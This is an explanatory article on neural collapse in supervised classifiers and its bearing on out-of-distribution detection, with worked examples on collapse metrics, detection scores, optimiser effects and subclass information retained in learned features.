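# Neural collapse in supervised training and the loss of domain-specific information in learned features

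## Features, unfamiliar inputs and how detection is measured

Neural collapse is a pattern that appears late in the training of neural network classifiers. If training continues long after a network has stopped making mistakes on its training images, the network comes to represent all images of a class by nearly the same vector, and the vectors of the different classes form a symmetric arrangement. Out-of-distribution detection is a separate subject that deals with identifying inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier was trained on. Users need this because the classifier can only assign an input to one of those classes.

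Here, in-distribution (ID) inputs come from the classes and the source that supplied the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs do not. A network that retains little about an image beyond its class may have discarded the information needed to recognize OOD images. Some researchers blame this loss for detectors that fail on narrow datasets, such as medical images. Others have found that OOD inputs are easier to detect when the features of each class cluster more tightly.

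### A classifier in two parts

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, the paper that gave the phenomenon its name, treat a classifier as two machines in a row. All the layers but the last turn an image $x$ into a vector $h(x)$ of $p$ numbers, its feature. In ResNet-50, a common image network, $p$ is 2,048. The last layer is linear. It holds a weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$ for each of the $C$ classes and computes one number per class, the logit $f_c(x) = w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c$. The network answers with the class that has the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

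$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Training adjusts both parts together to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class. The loss is 0.105 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.010 at 0.99. It reaches zero only at a probability of exactly 1, which no finite logits produce, so training keeps changing the features even after the network classifies every training image correctly. Such a network could keep lowering the loss just by scaling up its logits, but weight decay limits this by shrinking the weights slightly at each step. For plain gradient descent, this amounts to a penalty on the weights' squared size. Papyan and colleagues set the decay to $5 \times 10^{-4}$ for most of their datasets and to $10^{-4}$ for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday things.

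To describe how the features spread out, let $\mu_c$ be the mean feature of class $c$ and $\mu_G$ the mean over all training images. With equally large classes, the total covariance of the features is the sum of two parts:

$$\Sigma_T = \Sigma_B + \Sigma_W$$

The between-class part $\Sigma_B$ is the average of $(\mu_c - \mu_G)(\mu_c - \mu_G)^\top$ over the classes, and the within-class part $\Sigma_W$ is the average of $(h - \mu_c)(h - \mu_c)^\top$ over the images. For example, suppose the features are one-dimensional, and one class has features 1 and 3 while another has 7 and 9. The class means are 2 and 8, and the overall mean is 5. The total variance is 10, of which 9 is between the classes and 1 is within them.

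The differences between the class means and the overall mean add up to zero, so the between-class part of the variation spans at most $C-1$ directions for $C$ classes. For six classes in a ResNet-50, that is five directions out of 2,048. If the within-class part shrinks towards zero, almost all the variation among the training features lies in those five directions.

### Labels and earlier training

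Supervised training uses class labels. Self-supervised training builds its task from the inputs, for example by requiring similar features for two altered crops of the same photograph. A pretrained model has already trained on a large, varied dataset before the task at hand. A model can be pretrained without being self-supervised, and vice versa. DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, is both. A ResNet-50 that starts from ImageNet weights is pretrained, but with labels. A network that starts from random weights and learns only from unlabelled pathology slides is self-supervised but not pretrained.

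When DINOv2 detects something that a pathology classifier misses, the reason may be that DINOv2 was trained without labels, that it was trained on a much broader range of images, or both. The comparison alone cannot separate these explanations. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on new labels complicates the comparison further because it changes the model's features, whereas a frozen model keeps them.

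The literature's terms can be confusing. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) uses "pre-trained" for a classifier that has simply finished training on its own ID classes. Supervised contrastive learning resembles many self-supervised methods in form, but it belongs with supervised training because it uses labels to draw images of the same class together.

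### An unseen tissue and a handwritten digit

In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) train a classifier on six of the nine tissue types in the Colon dataset, a collection of small microscope images, and withhold the other three. An image of a withheld type is out-of-distribution (OOD) because it belongs to none of the six training classes, and so is a digit from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten numerals. The classifier will still assign each of them to one of the six. The withheld tissue is called in-domain OOD because it is an unseen class from the same visual context, with the same stain and microscope texture as the training images. The digit is called out-of-domain OOD because its whole visual context is different.

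A person would reject the digit at a glance, using properties that don't help tell the six tissues apart. These properties are domain features. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) define them as the smallest set of properties $x_d$ that is sufficient to identify the domain and is independent of the properties $x_y$ that identify the class. They write this independence as $I(x_d; x_y) = 0$, where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. In single-domain data, all classes share the same domain. Their paper, *Domain Feature Collapse*, argues that supervised training on such data removes the domain features from the representation, and calls this effect domain feature collapse.

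The definition requires exact independence, which is a strong condition, so the 2026 paper relaxes it to approximate independence. Domains also nest, as cats do within mammals and mammals within animals, so someone has to choose where a domain ends. Under this definition, ImageNet has almost no domain features because its classes cover so many contexts.

A property that every training image shares moves only the overall mean $\mu_G$ and appears in neither part of the covariance. Measurements on training images alone therefore cannot show whether the network would react if that property changed. This has to be tested with an image that lacks the property, such as the digit.

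Most benchmarks sort OOD data differently, into "near" and "far". For example, *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs, as near to ImageNet and MNIST as far from it. Both are out-of-domain for the tissue classifier. A dataset's distance also depends on which dataset it is compared with. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) measured this distance with a separate image-and-text model. SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, was at a middling distance from the small-photograph sets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and far from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

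### Four scores

A detector reduces an input to one number and compares it with a threshold. In the versions below, a higher number means a more familiar input, and negating it gives an OOD score.

The oldest of the four is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline:

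$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \, p(c \mid x)$$

This detector uses only the network's final probabilities. These are badly misleading if taken at face value, since a digit classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. But real digits tended to score even higher, and detection depends only on how inputs rank against each other.

Energy, the score of Liu and colleagues, goes back one step to the logits. At the usual setting it is

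$$-E(x) = \log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)}$$

MSP differs from the energy score because softmax ignores the overall level of the logits. Logits of (5, 1, 0) and (10, 6, 5) both give a top probability of 0.976, but their negative energies are 5.02 and 10.02. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a CIFAR-10 classifier that gave a CIFAR-10 image and a house number nearly equal top probabilities, 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

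MSP and energy depend on the feature only through the last layer. With six classes and 2,048 feature dimensions, at least 2,042 independent directions have no effect on any logit, so an input could differ from all the training data along any of them without changing either score. The remaining two scores use the feature directly.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

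$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \, -(h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma_W^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance scales each deviation by the usual spread within a class, so a small step in a direction where training features hardly vary counts as much as a large step in a direction where they vary widely. Published results under this name often include more than the formula. Lee and colleagues also combine several layers and slightly alter each input before scoring it. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and a threshold that kept 95% of familiar images, the formula alone rejected 54.5% of images of house numbers, while the full method rejected 96.4%.

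The k-nearest-neighbour score of Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, does without class means and covariances. It scales every feature to length one, $z = h / \lVert h \rVert$, and takes the distance from the new input to its $k$-th closest training image:

$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

The CIFAR-10 experiments used $k = 50$. The method requires the stored features of the training set and no assumptions about the shape of the classes, but scaling the features removes any signal in their length.

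None of the four scores is best in every case. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that which scores are competitive depends on the geometry of the network's features. A poor result from one score is therefore weak evidence that the features lack the information, since another score might still detect it. Poor results from all four are stronger evidence, though still not proof.

### FPR@95 and AUROC

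Suppose a detector scores twenty tiles of familiar tissue and twenty digits, and let a higher score now mean a less familiar input. These numbers are invented:

| OOD score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tiles | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Digits | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

FPR@95 is the error rate on the negative class at the threshold where the detector correctly identifies 95% of the positive class, so lower is better. Its value can change with the choice of positive class, even when the detector and scores stay the same. If ID is the positive class, the detector must accept 19 of the 20 tiles, so it accepts everything that scores 4 or less. This includes two of the 20 digits, so FPR@95 is 10%. If OOD is the positive class, the detector must flag 19 of the 20 digits, so it flags everything that scores 3 or more. This includes ten of the 20 familiar tiles,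 so FPR@95 is 50%.

AUROC avoids the choice of a threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more OOD-like score than a random ID input, so one can compute it by counting pairs. Of the 400 pairs of a digit and a tile, the digit scoring 1 ranks above no tiles, the digit scoring 3 ranks above ten, and each of the eighteen digits scoring 5 ranks above nineteen. That makes 352 pairs, or an AUROC of 88%, compared with 50% for chance. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that swapping the positive class and reversing the scores leaves AUROC unchanged. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, notes that AUROC averages over all thresholds. This is a weakness because a hospital would have to run its detector at a single threshold.

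Papers define FPR@95 in two ways, depending on whether ID or OOD is the positive class. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats ID as positive, as do Liu and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025). Yang and colleagues (2026) treat OOD as positive. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, calls OOD the positive class but sets the threshold so that 95% of ID data is correctly classified, which is the ID-positive convention. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) complained that studies cite one another but switch between the two definitions without explanation. Results within a single paper can still be compared, but a difference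 between two papers may come only from the definition.

Yang and colleagues' 2025 paper reports measured figures for the tissue classifier, a ResNet-50 that started from ImageNet weights and then trained on the tissue labels. With MSP, its FPR@95 was 59.1% on unseen tissue and 38.2% on MNIST digits. (The 53% that the abstract gives for MNIST is the average over eight out-of-domain datasets.) The k-nearest-neighbour score on the same network lowered these rates to 40.0% and 26.7%. On features from a frozen DINOv2, which had never trained on the tissue labels, the same score had an FPR@95 of 0.0% on the digits and 67.4% on unseen tissue.

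## The 2020 discovery of neural collapse and why training favours it

Papyan and colleagues discovered neural collapse by training image classifiers long after they had stopped making mistakes on their training images, and measuring how their features changed. They call the period after the training error reaches zero the terminal phase of training. In practice they counted it from 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% for ImageNet, because several standard datasets contain mislabelled images that sometimes keep a network from reaching 100%.

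Papyan and colleagues trained three families of image network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and ImageNet. They used the same number of training images for every class in a dataset, which meant cutting ImageNet to 600 per class. Training lasted 350 epochs, or passes through the data (300 for ImageNet), and used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of images. For each of the 21 pairings of network and dataset, they tried 25 learning rates (ten on ImageNet) and kept the model with the lowest test error at the end of training. At chosen epochs, they passed the training images through the network and computed the class means and covariances of the last-layer features.

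### Four properties and their metrics

Papyan and colleagues describe the state that these networks approach by four properties, NC1 to NC4.

NC1 is variability collapse. The features of each class shrink to their class mean, so the within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ goes to zero. The same label also stands for the number that measures it:

$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

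Here $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of the between-class covariance. An ordinary inverse doesn't exist, because the class means vary in at most $C-1$ directions. The pseudoinverse inverts $\Sigma_B$ in those directions and gives zero in the others. In the earlier example of two classes with one-dimensional features, at 1 and 3 and at 7 and 9, NC1 is $1/(9 \times 2)$, or about 0.056. If the features tighten to 1.9 and 2.1 for one class and 7.9 and 8.1 for the other, NC1 falls to about 0.0006. Multiplying every feature by ten leaves NC1 unchanged, so a network cannot lower it just by making its features smaller.

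Because of the pseudoinverse, NC1 also counts within-class variation only along directions in which the class means differ. If the tightened features gain a second coordinate, in which the two class means agree but the images within each class vary with a variance of 4, NC1 is still 0.0006. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, instead use the ratio $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_W)/\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_B)$, which counts all directions and is 0.45 for the same features. So two papers can report very different values of "NC1" for one network, and features with a low value of the original metric can still contain other detail, such as differences between subclasses.

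Under NC2, the class means approach equal lengths and equal pairwise angles once the overall mean $\mu_G$ is subtracted. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF. Papyan and colleagues tracked how much the lengths varied relative to their average, how much the cosines between pairs of class means varied, and how far those cosines were on average from $-1/(C-1)$, the value in a simplex ETF.

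NC3 is self-duality. The classifier's weight vector for each class comes to point in the same direction as the centred mean of that class. To measure this, one stacks the weight vectors into a matrix $W$ and the centred class means into a matrix $M$, scales each matrix to a norm of one, and takes the squared distance between them:

$$\left\lVert \frac{W^\top}{\lVert W\rVert_F} - \frac{M}{\lVert M\rVert_F} \right\rVert_F^2$$

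Under NC4, the network assigns each image to the class whose mean is nearest to the image's feature. The metric for NC4 is the share of images on which the network and this nearest-mean rule disagree.

All of these measures fell during training and kept falling well into the terminal phase, when the networks made no training errors. Over the same period, test accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points, and the networks' answers became harder to change by altering an image. Papyan and colleagues count both as benefits of collapse. However, the gains in accuracy are small, and accuracy fell in three of the 21 pairings, most of all for DenseNet on ImageNet, from 65.0% to 62.4%. The measurements also don't establish that collapse caused the improvements, since longer training could improve a network in other ways.

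### The simplex ETF

The angle between class means in a simplex ETF depends only on the number of classes. Suppose $C$ vectors have length one, add up to zero and have the same cosine $a$ between every pair. The squared length of their sum is $C + C(C-1)a$. This must be zero, so

$$a = -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

With three classes the cosine is $-1/2$ and the angle is 120 degrees, so the class means form an equilateral triangle around the overall mean. With four they form a regular tetrahedron. With ten, as in CIFAR-10, the cosine is $-1/9$ and the angle is about 96 degrees. With the thousand classes of ImageNet the angle is 90.06 degrees. When there are many classes, their means are therefore almost perpendicular to one another.

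One can construct a simplex ETF by taking the unit vectors along the $C$ coordinate axes and subtracting their mean from each. For three classes this gives, up to scale, the vectors $(2,-1,-1)$, $(-1,2,-1)$ and $(-1,-1,2)$. Each has a squared length of 6 and each pair has an inner product of $-3$, so the cosine of the angle between any two is $-1/2$. The three vectors lie in a plane because the coordinates of each add up to zero. Rotating or rescaling all of them together gives another simplex ETF.

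No other arrangement keeps the closest pair of classes as far apart in angle. The squared length of a sum of vectors cannot be negative, so the average cosine between pairs of $C$ equal-length vectors is at least $-1/(C-1)$. The largest cosine is at least the average, and it equals $-1/(C-1)$ only when all the cosines are equal.

### Treating the features as free variables

Explaining collapse from first principles is hard because the features depend on millions of weights through many layers. In *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) proposed a simpler model that leaves out the earlier layers. Their unconstrained features model treats the feature of every training image as a free variable, which training can adjust directly along with the last layer's weights. This is an extreme version of the reasonable assumption that a network with many more parameters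 than training images can give those images almost any features it needs.

Mixon and colleagues used a squared loss, which penalises the difference between the network's outputs and a target of 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. They added no penalty on the size of weights or features. Collapsed solutions then have zero loss, but so do many others. For instance, moving a feature in any direction perpendicular to all the weight vectors leaves the outputs unchanged. In this version, the starting point favours collapse. If features and weights both start near zero, one component of them grows exponentially at first, while the rest stays bounded. In this component, all features of a class are equal and proportional to the class's weight vector, and the weight vectors add up to zero. In a small simulation with three classes of three images each, gradient descent came closer to full collapse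 the closer to zero it started.

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, moved the model closer to ordinary practice by using cross-entropy and a penalty on squared size. With $n$ images in each class, cross-entropy loss $\ell$ and features $h_{c,i}$, the quantity to minimise is

$$\frac{1}{Cn}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(W h_{c,i} + b,\, c) + \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_H}{2}\sum_{c,i}\lVert h_{c,i}\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_b}{2}\lVert b\rVert^2$$

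In practice, weight decay penalises the weights of every layer, not the features. Zhu and colleagues defend penalising the features in place of the earlier layers' weights by arguing that, for inputs of limited size, small weights in those layers imply small features.

They proved that every global minimum of this quantity is fully collapsed if the classes are equally large and the features have at least as many dimensions as there are classes. If the features have more dimensions than there are classes, there are also no other local minima. At every other point where the slope is zero, some direction leads further down, so gradient descent from a random start will almost surely not get stuck there. This result is stronger than a proof that collapse is optimal, because training can fail to find an optimum.

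### Why the features of a class merge

The case for NC1 takes only a few lines. Hold the classifier fixed, take all $n$ images of one class, and replace each feature $h_i$ by the class mean $\bar h$. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the feature, which means that its value at an average is at most the average of its values:

$$\ell(W\bar h + b) \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(W h_i + b)$$

So the replacement cannot raise the loss. It also lowers the penalty, because

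$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert h_i\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar h\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert h_i - \bar h\rVert^2$$

and the last term disappears. If the features of a class differ at all, merging them is a strict improvement. This holds for any classifier weights, good or bad.

A small example separates the two effects. Suppose there are two classes, the features have two coordinates, and the logit of the correct class exceeds the other logit by exactly the first coordinate. Two images of the same class have features $(1, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$. Their losses are 0.313 and 0.049, with an average of 0.181. Moving both to their mean, $(2, 0)$, lowers the average loss to 0.127 and the average squared length from 6 to 4. The loss falls because the images no longer differ in the first coordinate. The second coordinate doesn't affect the loss, so only the penalty favours removing it.

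Information that the classifier does not use is like that second coordinate. In this model, discarding it leaves the cross-entropy loss unchanged and reduces the weight decay penalty. It is less clear how strongly this applies to a real network, where weight decay acts on features only indirectly and the earlier layers may need extra computation to remove a property.

### Why the class means spread out

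Once each class has a single feature $h_c$, the loss depends on the margins by which the right class wins. Leaving out the biases, the margin of class $c$ over class $j$ is $m_{cj} = (w_c - w_j)\cdot h_c$, and the loss on class $c$ is

$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{j\neq c} e^{-m_{cj}}\Big)$$

Larger margins lower the loss. Scaling up the weights and features would enlarge all the margins, but it would also increase the penalty. The problem is then to find the weight vectors and features that give the lowest loss when the total squared length of each is fixed.

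The loss is convex in the margins too. For a given average margin, it is therefore lowest when all the margins are equal. The average itself works out as

$$\bar m = \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_c (w_c - \bar w)\cdot h_c$$

where $\bar w$ is the mean of the weight vectors. An inner product of vectors with limited length is largest when they point the same way, so the best choice is to make $h_c$ proportional to $w_c - \bar w$. Any length spent on $\bar w$ is wasted because it cancels out of every margin, so $\bar w$ should be zero. This makes the features proportional to the weight vectors, which is NC3.

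If $h_c = a\,w_c$, the margin of $c$ over $j$ is $a(\lVert w_c\rVert^2 - w_c\cdot w_j)$, and the margin of $j$ over $c$ is $a(\lVert w_j\rVert^2 - w_c\cdot w_j)$. These margins are equal only if $w_c$ and $w_j$ have the same length. When all lengths are the same, equal margins mean equal inner products, and therefore equal angles. Vectors with equal lengths, equal pairwise angles and a sum of zero form a simplex ETF.

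For class vectors of length one, the simplex gives a margin of 1.5 between any two of three classes, compared with 1 if the vectors were perpendicular. With ten classes the margin is 1.11, so the advantage shrinks quickly as classes are added.

Papyan and colleagues derived the same figure with a different argument, which assumes NC1. They imagined sending the class over a noisy channel, where each class mean is a codeword of limited strength and the small remaining variation within a class is random noise. As the noise goes to zero, the codewords that a receiver is least likely to confuse form a simplex ETF. They also showed that NC3 and NC4 follow from NC1 and NC2 if the last layer is optimal for its features, for instance if it achieves a fixed margin with the smallest weights.

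These arguments depend only on the number of classes and which images share a label, not on what the images contain.

### From the model to deep networks

The model's main weakness is its assumption that features can be chosen freely. In a real network, some arrangements of features are easier to produce than others, depending on the data, and a penalty on the weights of all layers need not have the same optimum as a penalty on free features. Súkeník and colleagues acknowledge this criticism, which two of them had helped to make in an earlier paper. They also acknowledge the objection that the model's features change differently during training from those of a real network. They then prove that the optimum is nevertheless the same for very deep networks.

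Their result covers residual networks (ResNets) and transformers, the architecture behind current language models. In both, each block adds its output to its input, so a deeper network can make the same overall change with a smaller total penalty. Suppose each block multiplies a number by $1 + x$, at a penalty of $x^2$, and the network has to multiply its input by $e \approx 2.718$. A single block needs $x = 1.72$, for a penalty of 2.95. Ten blocks need $x = 0.105$ each, for a total penalty of 0.11, and a hundred blocks reduce the total to about 0.01. In the limit of many blocks, the network can move its features wherever it needs to with almost no penalty. Only the last layer and its penalty then remain, which gives the unconstrained features model.

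Súkeník and colleagues conclude that all global optima of a deep enough network are nearly collapsed, and that their distance from full collapse shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the depth. They also trained networks of 2 to 34 blocks for 5,000 epochs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of film reviews. The collapse metrics improved with depth, as the theory predicts, even though gradient descent is not guaranteed to find a global optimum.

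The theorem applies in full to blocks with one linear layer. For blocks with two, the more usual design, it requires the penalty on all layers but the last to weaken as the network gets deeper. With a constant penalty, the optimum doesn't collapse for some datasets. The proof constructs a network in which a separate group of blocks carries each training image to its target. This construction shows how low the loss can go, but no one would expect a trained network to look like it.

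### The optimiser matters too

Zhu and colleagues expected neural collapse to occur with any training algorithm, and in their experiments a ResNet-18 collapsed with SGD, with Adam (which adapts the step size for each weight) and with L-BFGS, a quite different method. In *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that AdamW, a close relative of Adam, is an exception. They trained about 3,900 small networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, varying the optimiser, learning rate, momentum and weight decay.

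Adam adds the weight-decay term to the gradient before rescaling it, whereas AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step. This difference could affect whether the class weight vectors sum to zero, as they must in a collapsed network. The softmax probabilities always add up to one, so under plain SGD the gradients for the different classes cancel in this sum, and weight decay alone shrinks it to zero exponentially. Adam and AdamW rescale each entry of the gradient, so the gradients no longer cancel. Zhao and colleagues analyse an extreme case in which only the sign of each entry counts. For $C$ classes, one entry then has one sign and $C-1$ have the other, which leaves an imbalance of $C-2$ at every step. With decay as a separate step, the sum settles at a positive value. With decay inside the gradient, the decay term eventually becomes large enough to flip signs, and the sum can return to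 zero if the learning rate decreases suitably.

The proof covers only this simplified case, with the features already fixed in a simplex, but the trained networks behaved similarly. For each optimiser, these are the final values in the run with the lowest NC3 among those with more than 99% training accuracy:

| Optimiser | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Adam | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
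| AdamW | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

Training with AdamW produced the tightest classes and the class means closest to a simplex, but the weight vectors did not line up with those means. Zhao and colleagues call this partial neural collapse. A low NC1 alone is therefore not enough to distinguish it from full collapse.

The metrics never reach zero in practice, and none of the values in the table is zero. They level off at small positive numbers that depend on the dataset and the architecture, so there is no agreed threshold below which a network counts as collapsed. Zhao and colleagues compare each metric with its value at the start of training. They leave NC4 out of their main analysis because it held whenever training accuracy approached 100%, regardless of the other three metrics.

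Weight decay was necessary for clear collapse in all their settings, and more of it generally made collapse stronger until the network stopped learning. They don't rule out that a network without weight decay would collapse if trained forever. Accuracy is a poor guide to the degree of collapse. When they gradually shifted the weight decay from AdamW's form to Adam's, the collapse metrics improved smoothly while validation accuracy hardly changed.

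### When the conditions fail

Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four conditions under which researchers expect neural collapse. The number of classes can be at most one more than the number of feature dimensions, the classes must be equally large, identical or very similar inputs must have the same label, and training must continue after the training error reaches zero.

The number of classes is limited because $C$ vectors can form a simplex ETF only in a space of at least $C-1$ dimensions. ResNet-50 features have 2,048 dimensions, more than enough for the thousand classes of ImageNet. *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) works out what replaces the simplex when there are too few dimensions. In its version of the free-features model, the features of each class still merge, and the class vectors spread out so that the largest cosine between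 any two is as small as possible. Four classes in two dimensions, for example, go to the corners of a square. The angles are no longer equal, since neighbouring classes are 90 degrees apart and opposite ones 180.

Unequal class sizes disrupt the arrangement of the class means more than the merging of features within each class. Sun and Shi (2024), in *Understanding Representation of Deep Equilibrium Models from Neural Collapse Perspective*, analyse a model with a few large classes and several small ones. At the minimum of the loss, the features of each class still coincide, but the class means no longer form the simplex or align with the classifier. In severe cases, the weight vectors of the small classes converge on a single direction, which is called minority collapse. The network then gives all the small classes the same probability for any input, so it cannot tell them apart.

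Language models meet none of the four conditions. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it, so it can be treated as a classifier with one class per token. Wu and Papyan trained 230 such models, with between 3.4 million and 205 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by larger language models. The models had 29,233 classes but at most 1,024 feature dimensions. Token counts were uneven, averaging about 16,000 with a standard deviation of more than 32,000. Many contexts have no single right answer. Over half of the sequences begin with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows in only three-quarters of those. No model trained for more than ten epochs, and none could have reached zero error.

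Part of the pattern still appeared as the models grew and trained for longer. The features for a given next token clustered more tightly relative to the distances between tokens, and predictions agreed more often with the nearest-mean rule. The class means could not form a simplex, but they spread more evenly over a sphere. The weight vectors did not align with the class means.

The obstacle to neural collapse in language models is the task, not the architecture. Súkeník and colleagues point out that we shouldn't expect collapse in pretraining, where one context can have several continuations. Their theorem does apply to a transformer that sorts texts into fixed categories, as in their experiment with film reviews labelled positive or negative.

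### Images outside the training set

The theory so far concerns training images, and Papyan and colleagues measured NC1, NC2 and NC3 only on the training set. They measured NC4 on test images, which gives indirect evidence of how far collapse extends to them.

By the end of training, the networks gave nearly the same answers on test images as the nearest-mean rule. The ResNets reached a test accuracy of 89.4% on CIFAR-10, 66.2% on CIFAR-100 and 64.5% on ImageNet, compared with nearly 100% on the training images. Most of the misclassified test images must therefore have been closer to the mean of another class than to the mean of their own. This shows that collapse is weaker on test data than on training data, and the gap is widest on the hardest datasets.

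Zhu and colleagues also trained networks on images with randomly assigned labels, and the training features still collapsed. The images in such a "class" have nothing in common that a new image could share, so this collapse reflects memorisation and cannot extend to test data. Gao and colleagues trained models whose class vectors formed the same optimal figure, but with different rotations or with the classes at different corners. The models did equally well on the training set, but their test performance varied widely.

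The free-features model makes no prediction about out-of-distribution images. Mixon and colleagues state that its features exist only for the training set, so a new image has no variable for the loss or the penalty to act on. A real network does compute a feature for a new image, but that feature depends on what the earlier layers have learned to respond to.

In a fully collapsed classifier, how well the scores introduced earlier work depends on where the new image's last-layer feature lands. If it lands on a class mean, it is identical to the features of that class's training images, and no score computed from it can detect the new image. If it lands on the overall mean $\mu_G$, all the logits are equal, and the maximum softmax probability drops to its lowest possible value, $1/C$. If it differs from a class mean only in a direction perpendicular to every weight vector, the logits are the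 same as at the class mean, and only a distance-based score such as Mahalanobis or k-nearest-neighbour can flag the image.

Tight training classes make the third case easier to detect, because they vary so little that even a modest displacement stands out. They don't help detect an image that the network places on a class mean. Determining whether unfamiliar images tend to land at right angles to the class means or on top of them requires measurements on such images.

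## What survives inside a collapsed class

If all images in a class had exactly the same features, those features could not be used to tell the images apart. In real networks, the features are only nearly identical, and *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) argues that standard training may not produce collapse at all. Even a tiny spread within a class can have structure, so a low NC1 does not show that the features have lost all information except the label.

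### Absent, faint and unused information

Information about a property that varies within a class, such as the breed of a cat, is absent from the features if no classifier, however flexible, can predict the breed from them better than from the label "cat" alone. It is faint if the features depend on the breed, but the differences are very small compared with the distances between classes. It is unused if the network's last layer ignores it. Faint information often goes unused, but the last layer also ignores large differences that lie at right angles to its weight vectors.

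To test whether features retain a property, researchers usually freeze the network and train a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the property from the features. If the probe succeeds on new images, the information is present, but if it fails, a more flexible classifier might still succeed.

A probe can read very faint information, as an invented example shows. Suppose two classes have means of 10 and −10 on the first coordinate, with no variation within either class. Each class consists of two equally large subclasses. The second coordinate averages 0.01 in one subclass and −0.01 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.002 within each subclass. Another hundred coordinates contain only random noise, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. The total variance is about 0.01 within classes and 100 between them, a ratio of about 0.0001. The original NC1 metric is exactly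 zero, because it measures variation only along directions in which the class means differ.

A linear probe can give the second coordinate a weight of 1,000 and all the others a weight of zero. This turns 0.01 into 10, and the probe picks the wrong subclass for about three images in ten million. Raw distances are almost useless for telling the subclasses apart. The squared distance between two images of a class averages 0.0200 if they share a subclass and 0.0204 if they don't, but it varies by about 0.003 from pair to pair. Dividing each coordinate by its spread within the class, as the Mahalanobis distance does, would not help, because all these spreads are about 0.01.

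The probe succeeds because it is trained with subclass labels, which identify the direction that separates the subclasses. An OOD detector has no such labels, so it may be unable to use the same information.

The example also suggests why faint information might persist. In the free-features model, merging the features of a class helps because it reduces their average squared length. Here, merging the two subclasses would reduce that average by only 0.0001, from about 100.

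### Hidden classes in CIFAR-10

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether a network's features still distinguish classes that share a training label. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the merged labels for about 350 epochs, well past zero training error. NC1 and NC2, computed for the merged classes, fell as they do in ordinary training.

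If collapse were complete, the features of an airplane image would be as close to those of a dog, which shares its merged label, as to those of another airplane. To check this, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu computed the average squared distance between the features of every pair of original classes. Early in training, the features formed ten clusters, one for each original class, although the network had never seen those labels. The five merged clusters appeared later. At the end of training, images were still closer on average to others of their original class than to images of the class merged with it.

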